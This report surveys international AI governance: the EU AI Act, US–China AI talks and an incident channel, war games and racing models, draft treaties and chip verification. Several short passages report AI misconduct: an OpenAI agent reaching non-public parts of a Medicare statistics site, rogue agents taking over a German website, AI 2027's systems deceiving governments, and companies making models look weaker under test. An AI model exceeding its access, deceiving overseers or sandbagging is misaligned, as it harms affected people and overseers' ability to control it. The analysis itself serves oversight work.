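The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding treaty on AI, but it leaves its members a lot of freedom. It applies fully to public authorities, while each member decides how to deal with private companies. Members report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, but the conference cannot fine anyone.

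The convention excludes national defence and lets members exempt national security. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Even the UN panel, which has no binding powers, may study only non-military AI. The uses of AI that governments most fear from rivals are therefore covered almost entirely by non-binding texts.

The AI Act shows that lawmakers can also postpone a binding rule before anyone has to obey it. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that companies needed were late, a kind of problem Chayes and Chayes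 would expect. European governments also worried about falling behind the United States and China.

The postponement left the Act's rules for general-purpose models in place, and these matter more for frontier AI. Developers of the largest models must assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike the summit declarations, these rules have an office to enforce them and fines for violations. But they bind companies that sell in Europe, not the American or Chinese government.

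The UN's AI panel has 40 experts, who summarise research but do not recommend policy. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The panel could give governments a shared account of the risks, as scientists did for the ozone layer. But it has no right to inspect models or data centres, whereas the ozone scientists could sample the air themselves.

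### From Geneva to Washington

Since most frontier AI is American or Chinese, an understanding between those two governments could matter more than a declaration with 80 signatures. They decided in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and met in Geneva the following May. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were badly matched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialised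 channel for managing risk.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the current talks.

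The Lima statement required little change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Nobody can verify compliance either, because an officer with three minutes to decide may approve whatever the software recommends, and outsiders could not distinguish this from careful judgement. The statement could still help in a stag hunt, where each side might automate only because it expects the other to.

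The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then held no official talks on AI for more than two years. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks, although the summit produced no joint statement (AsiaNews, *Trump and Xi in Beijing*, 2026).

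At trade talks in Manhattan on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US kept chip export controls out of the discussion, though Beijing had persistently wanted to reopen them. China's commerce ministry counted this meeting as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

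According to ThePrint, American officials feared a future Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters had also just reported that a swarm of rogue OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents.

Trump did not want new limits on AI, and on the morning of Xi's visit to the White House he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with a session due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also agreed to sign a memorandum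 on preventing military crises.

The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry announced an "AI Dialogue". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". An analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* had expected the first meeting to settle at most basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but no public text contains such a definition.

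### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the November session took place. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have decided the presidents' conversation was enough.

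The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding, a hug and continuing friction over AI chips. The new American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Afterwards, each side described the outcome on AI differently:

- Trump said they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
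- Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.
- The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's wish to keep AI under human control but mentions no military pledge.

If there was a military pledge, its scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent applying it first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an attack and leave AI to choose every target. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the promise would work. It is a weaker public commitment than the Lima statement because one party has not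 confirmed it.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement, but the public texts leave out most of what it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* explains that these texts do not say which incidents call for a warning, who will send and receive it, or what either government should do next. Berkowitz (2026) raised the first of these questions on the day of the announcement, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

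An incident in June 2026 shows why these gaps matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

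If the agent had entered a Chinese health database instead, Chinese security staff would have seen an intrusion from American servers and had to guess whether a company had lost control of its software or a spy agency was responsible. To help them, OpenAI would first have had to notice what its agent had done and tell the US government. American officials would then have had to judge the incident serious enough to report and reach someone in Beijing who could hold back a response. A fast line between the two capitals would not have helped if OpenAI had taken two months to notice and report the incident. Australia also would not have learned of the actual intrusion through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

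The Chinese government might also not believe the message. A state caught spying could falsely blame a runaway agent, so the receiver would need evidence that the claim was true. The agent's activity logs might provide it, but they could also reveal how the model works and what the company was testing. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between proof and secrecy in weapons inspections.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off that better technology will not remove. Imagine that AI agents cause 1,000 security incidents a year, ten of which the other side could mistake for an attack. A rule that catches nine of those ten, but also flags 5% of the harmless 990, produces about 58 warnings a year. Only about one in six or seven concerns a dangerous incident, so the officials receiving them may stop paying attention. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms and miss more of the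 incidents that matter. (All these figures are invented.)

Governments have written rules for reporting incidents before. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. In the late 1980s the two countries added centres staffed day and night.

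Even a well-designed channel fails if one side does not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The present AI talks run through trade and finance officials, which gives them regular meetings and the presidents' attention. But it also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt them and that the officials in charge are not specialists in computer security. An AI channel should have its own technical staff and stay open when other talks stop.

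### Small exchanges, or a crisis first

People who favour modest cooperation accept that the US and Chinese governments distrust each other. Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said that talks between them rest on mutual interest rather than trust. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Each country could also improve its own safety rules in parallel, without a treaty, and let the other see enough to know that both were doing so.

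US–China talks on AI would produce more than statements if both governments ran the same safety tests on their own companies' models and exchanged the results. Each could then repeat some of the tests on models the other side had released. American researchers can already download many leading Chinese models, but the best American ones are closed, so Brookings rightly lists Chinese access to them among the questions the talks have to settle. Comparing tests would not slow a race, but it could give the two sides a common vocabulary, which they would need to define a violation of any stricter rule.

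On a more pessimistic view, governments will accept serious limits only after a crisis frightens them. Nuclear history gives this some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, and nuclear inspections were strengthened after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. But the naval powers agreed to deep cuts in 1922 without such a crisis, and the 2023 Chinese balloon incident shows that a crisis can also close diplomatic channels. Waiting for a crisis is especially dangerous if the crisis is an AI lead that nobody can reverse.

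When crises did lead to agreements, diplomats had already been working on them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had negotiated over nuclear tests for years before they signed the partial ban in 1963. A crisis is therefore more likely to lead to an AI agreement if a draft text and tested verification methods are ready beforehand. Without these, leaders under pressure would probably sign another declaration instead.

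The effort may already be over, though the evidence does not yet justify that conclusion. The first channel lapsed with one election, the second excludes the chips that China most wants to discuss, and the American president says he opposes strong regulation. The dialogue may have survived because neither government has to give anything up to continue it. But Trump, who wanted no new guardrails in September, spoke in favour of minimal ones in November, and both governments have publicly committed themselves to the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they still name no officials, set no threshold and announce no date for the next session, the case that the effort is over will be much stronger.

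### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

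The G20 includes most of the countries that matter for frontier AI, but it works by consensus and cannot punish anyone. The United States has already asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan, and China prefers the UN. Both might accept a line about human control, since Xi and Bessent already use similar words. Their agreement would mean little unless the text specified which decisions a person must make and how much time that person must be given.

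Disclosure of incidents is the most promising part, because it could include the countries that the US–China channel leaves out. With a five-day deadline and a duty to tell the affected country, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach in June or July, provided OpenAI had noticed it promptly. The deadline would need national laws, since only governments can compel companies to report. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Legislating first would be more persuasive, because a reporting duty in British law would give the other G20 members a working rule to copy and some evidence that Britain was serious, though it would lose Burnham some goodwill from the industry.

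## War games and written scenarios of an AI race

Since strict international limits on AI do not yet exist, researchers use games, mathematical models and written stories to explore how governments might behave under them. In Intelligence Rising, the longest-running of the games, teams compete to build advanced AI. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three of the facilitators learned.

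### How Intelligence Rising works

A typical game has 8 to 12 players, split into teams that represent the governments of the United States and China and technology companies from both countries. Each turn covers two years, during which a team can take two policy actions and divide its research effort among different technologies. Teams choose their moves without seeing each other's and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

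The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams build it on the last turn, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system but about 51% with three.

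Teams can also agree to slow down. In some games, the facilitator then privately asks each party whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put more effort into verification.

### What the facilitators saw

When research was public, companies almost always ended up racing each other, and in most games governments backed their own country's companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and the company teams often lectured governments about safety, so ignorance of the danger does not explain this behavior. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the choice to delay to teams that were ready to release the most advanced AI, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

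Races often ended in theft or violence. Stealing an opponent's model or research secrets was one of the most common moves, and in quite a few games the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force. A few games ended in nuclear war or included the use of nuclear weapons.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system together. When one did, at least one party with substantial research resources usually cheated. Players rushed many deals near the end, with too little time to settle what each side wanted.

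In the rarer good endings, players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strong verification. Some paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. Success often also depended on promising the losing side that it could keep its own form of government, because a state that expected to lose its independence had a reason to attack. Even then, players usually had to roll dice to determine whether the AI was safe.

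### What such games can show

Some of these results come from the rules of the games. A workshop has to end, so players who cheat on the last turn know that nobody can punish them later. The facilitators also decide how likely an attack is to succeed and how dangerous an AI system is.

The players were not typical of the people who would make these decisions. Most came through word of mouth, and 21 of the games took place in Britain. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The facilitators found that teams playing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those playing the American government, but this is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would act, since most of the people playing them were from Europe or the United States.

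The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory, and they often give no count for words like "common" and "few". The results are not a sound basis for estimating the chance of war or of a broken treaty.

The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because they already worried about AI safety and should have been more willing to wait than ordinary executives. They may, however, have exaggerated the recklessness of the companies they were playing. The games are most useful for finding problems that treaty drafters might miss, such as the need to reassure whoever falls behind.

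RAND runs a different kind of exercise, called Day After AGI, in which participants play senior American officials who must advise on a sudden AI crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The format is better for studying how one government responds than for studying a race between two governments.

### How rivalry and information affect risk

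Mathematical models replace the facilitator's judgement with stated assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

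Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Enmity is 1, and both teams have chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until the two are equal, at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

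If enmity is only 0.5, the same cut never gains a team more than 0.005, so neither team has a reason to make it. The table shows what the model's formulas give for these two teams and for two cases in which they know more.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

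Information about how far along the other teams are raises the risk, because a team takes more chances when it knows the race is close. If the leader is only slightly ahead and everyone knows it, the leader has to cut safety almost to zero to stay ahead. Adding more teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 80%.

This complicates the usual view in arms control that openness helps. But in the model the teams cannot make agreements, and they learn who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore another reason for Daley's proposal to separate evidence of compliance from other information.

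### When racing pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when a country would race whatever its rival did. In their RAND model, this happens if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

*A* is the value of reaching AGI first and *B* is the value of coming second. A cautious country facing a racing one has a chance *x* of being first. If either country races, both lose *c*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

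Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and caution leaves a country with a 25% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. If leaders think the shared cost is below 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think it is above 20, they are in a stag hunt, and mutual restraint can last.

The model assumes that both governments make the same estimate of the shared loss from a race. If their estimates differed, one optimistic government would be enough to start a race. Suppose one put the loss at 10 and the other at 30. The first would race, and the more worried government would then race too, because holding back would no longer spare it the loss.

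In a second version of the model, AGI can arrive in any of a series of rounds. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that racing has a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives, and that a country earns 1 more from a cautious round than from a round of racing alone. Mutual restraint then holds only while the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 9%. An agreement could therefore last for years and then collapse as AGI gets close. Even this result may be too optimistic, because a company that moves faster will often earn more in the meantime.

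Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of the game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems with harmful goals.

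In both RAND studies, cooperation depends on how much danger the two governments believe they share. The equations cannot measure that danger, so a government's choice may depend as much on scientific evidence about AI risk as on its rival's behaviour.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national programme to build superintelligence before China does, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for such a programme are also reasons to avoid it. The programme's supporters assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that other governments know this.

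If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it succeeded. They might hold back if they expected to win the race, but a race that close would leave little time for safety. A system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if its makers lost control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

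Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The published table has the last two numbers the wrong way round for the argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is low because joint restraint is worth much more than any other outcome.

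The argument is weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to monitor because it would look very different from civilian AI. But in 2026 the companies closest to building such systems sell their models to the public and train them in commercial data centres. A government might also race for economic gain without expecting a decisive military advantage, in which case much of the argument would not apply.

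### The case for moving faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. In the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about each other's strength and intentions helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

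Faster progress would shorten that period. Kreps adds that AGI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. Rival governments might even base their crisis forecasts on shared assumptions while keeping their systems private.

Her argument depends on governments being able to watch each other's progress, for example through published tests and the electricity their data centres use. She acknowledges that a state could be worse off if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. This is a serious difficulty, since a race gives both sides more to hide. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising observed that AI research had already become much more secretive over the years they ran the game.

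In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because companies cut corners to keep up. He points out that outside testers once had months with some new models and now often get days or weeks. His argument is stronger than Kreps's. The benefits she describes come mainly from openness, which governments could increase without speeding up. She also assumed full AGI was still 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the wait she feared will be short anyway, leaving little time for safety work.

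### Four paths and a story

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four paths that governments could take and rate the dangers of each. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI.

The Threat of Sabotage path resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea named by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Each state would deter the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. For this to work, AI projects need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out a rival government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of such threats.

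*AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows a fictional American company whose AI speeds up the company's research. China steals one of the company's models. The story splits into two endings after staff find signs that the newest model is working against them.

The table compares the endings with MIRI's four paths. "Lock-in" means that a harmful government or set of values becomes permanent.

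| Scenario | What happens | Main weakness | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Hard to carry out; delays AI's benefits | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | Starts an arms race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | Companies continue with few controls | Companies race and dangerous models spread | High | High | Medium | Medium |
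| Threat of sabotage | States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | May escalate | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| *AI 2027*, race | The US keeps using a model it has reason to distrust | AI systems deceive both governments and kill humanity | – | – | – | – |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The company rebuilds its models more safely | A small group gains enormous power | – | – | – | – |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, and they are for a halt that works. If states signed an agreement to halt but companies kept training in secret, the world could face many of the dangers of light regulation while believing it had avoided them.

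In the race ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems help negotiate a peace agreement that secretly serves the systems themselves, a danger that older treaties never faced. Governments that depend on AI to check an AI treaty would need some way to check the AI's work.

### How a treaty could become an empty promise

A treaty could also fail gradually, without any government deciding at the start to cheat. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful models for 20 years and have independent national regulators license others above a certain size. Suppose China signed such a treaty. It could lose its force in four steps:

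1. Regulators give way. They answer to a party and government that want Chinese AI to succeed. They overlook one under-reported training run, then accept a test in which a company made its model look weaker than it was.

2. Local officials protect a valued company. Their careers benefit from growth and investment, so they delay inspections and tidy up the records. Some local governments in Hebei and Shandong did something similar under China's air pollution plan of 2013–2017. They under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

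3. The company finds a loophole. It divides a large training run into smaller ones, uses some chips from the black market and combines the results. Four runs at 90% of the limit would use 3.6 times the permitted computation, though combining separate models would probably waste some of it.

4. The national government loses interest. While China needs foreign chips, a breach could cost it a lot. Once it can make enough of its own, leaving becomes cheaper, and Beijing openly backs a project that breaks the rules. The United States responds in kind.

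Until the last step, leaders in Beijing might believe that China was complying. Foreign inspectors who relied on Beijing's reports would believe it too, so they would need to visit the sites and count the chips themselves. China already accepts international inspections in its civil nuclear industry. A treaty body could also offer local regulators equipment and training, which would let it see how the regulators worked without accusing anyone.

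The United States could follow the same path, and it may be the larger obstacle. American regulators also face political pressure, as the rush to approve H200 exports showed. States and towns compete for data centres, and the federal government might protect a leading company for fear of losing to China. In Intelligence Rising, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. American companies could also challenge a treaty's rules in court, or move some of their training to countries that had not signed it.

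The United States could defect sooner than China, because the country that is ahead gives up the most by stopping. Treaties need the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, and a new president can abandon what the last one agreed, as happened with the Iran deal in 2018. But American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make a large secret programme harder to hide. The bigger risk may be secret evasion in China, and refusal to join or open withdrawal in the United States. A treaty would need strong inspections to catch evasion, and a long notice period and penalties to discourage withdrawal.

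### Can diplomats keep up?

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left to negotiate. In September 2025, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

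Some evidence suggests that this date is too early. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Their methods achieved only 15% and 2% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

The table shows how long some earlier agreements took.

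| Treaty | Time to negotiate | Further time to enter into force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 3 months | 18 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 15 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Nearly 3 years | Not in force after 30 years |
| INF Treaty | 6 years | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years | More than 4 years |

If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and moved as fast as the Washington naval talks of 1921, the treaty would enter into force in the autumn of 2028. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project's timeline is right. The quickest agreements also had no international inspectors, but an AI treaty would probably need them, along with monitoring technology that engineers are still developing.

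Politics caused much of the delay in the slower cases. The INF talks broke down for more than a year, then made rapid progress once Soviet policy changed. Governments can also act before a treaty is ready. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated a ban, although the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A similar freeze on the largest AI training runs could begin within weeks if Washington and Beijing both wanted it. The freeze would be fragile without inspections, but it would delay the systems the forecasters expect and give negotiators more time.

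## Proposed agreements to slow or halt AI, and how they might be evaded

Two research groups have worked out in detail what governments could sign to slow AI down. MIRI, which rates a halt as the safest of its four paths, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would let AI advance under joint supervision, in July 2026. Both groups accept that governments are not ready to sign.

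### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Its main limit is on the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer).

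| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report their code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs that were already common in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft does not try to recall them and only limits how much more people may train them. It allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

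The draft would also control chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared site and register the chips' location, type and serial numbers. The government would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could not break the main limit quickly.

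The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other states could join later. A technical body would do the daily work. Its head could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Other members could respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then act to disrupt the project. They could do the same to a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues think it is essential to cover such countries, because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

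The council's voting rule could undermine all this. The council approves challenge inspections, and it can act only by consensus. If that rule applies to inspections of the council's own members, the United States and China could each block a visit to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting each power use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

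### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. Most of the timetable below comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of *AI 2040*. The description of the pause on new training comes from *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1.

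| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China declare their chips and pause new training while they negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, below a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and those systems work on AI safety |
| About 2040 | Governments conclude that they can trust AI with some critical decisions, and superintelligence follows |

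Each government would regulate its own companies, and auditors from the other country would check the data centres. Companies would also publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* that they should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check a developer's safety work, and no company could gain a lead by keeping a better method secret.

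In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapses, Plan A calls for destroying the data centres built since it began. Otherwise a renewed race would go faster, because the world would have far more chips than at the start of the deal. To make this possible, each country could hold a switch that disables its rival's chips, or each could build its data centres where its rival can easily reach them, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

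Plan A puts the chance of a deal like the one it describes at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates that even with such a deal, the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

### How inspectors would check

Verification of AI limits usually begins with chips, because frontier AI needs many of them. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellites and spies without permission, but it needs consent to visit a data centre, and some checks would require new hardware. The table groups the main methods into five layers.

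| Layer | What it could show | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many exist and who bought them | Partly; makers have sales records, but these lose track of smuggled chips |
| Visiting data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Inspectors could start at once if governments admitted them |
| Checking what the chips compute | Whether they are training a model or running a finished one | Only in early form |
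| Intelligence | Large undeclared buildings, power use and purchases | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Partly; there is no international scheme |

On-site inspections require little technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count the chips at a site and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips whose location can be verified remotely could later replace some of these inspections.

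It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the data passing between machines. The operator would commit to those records so that nobody could change them later. Inspectors would pick some at random and repeat the computation on a computer with no outside connection. If the operator had reported the work honestly, the results should match.

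Selecting records at random reduces how much work inspectors have to repeat. If 1% of the records in a data centre were false, repeating the work described in 300 of them would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But they can only test work that the devices recorded, so they also need to know that no hidden chips are running.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that this technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are modest by the industry's standards, but few people are working on the technology. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met to plan the work, and says the effort to build up the field is only beginning.

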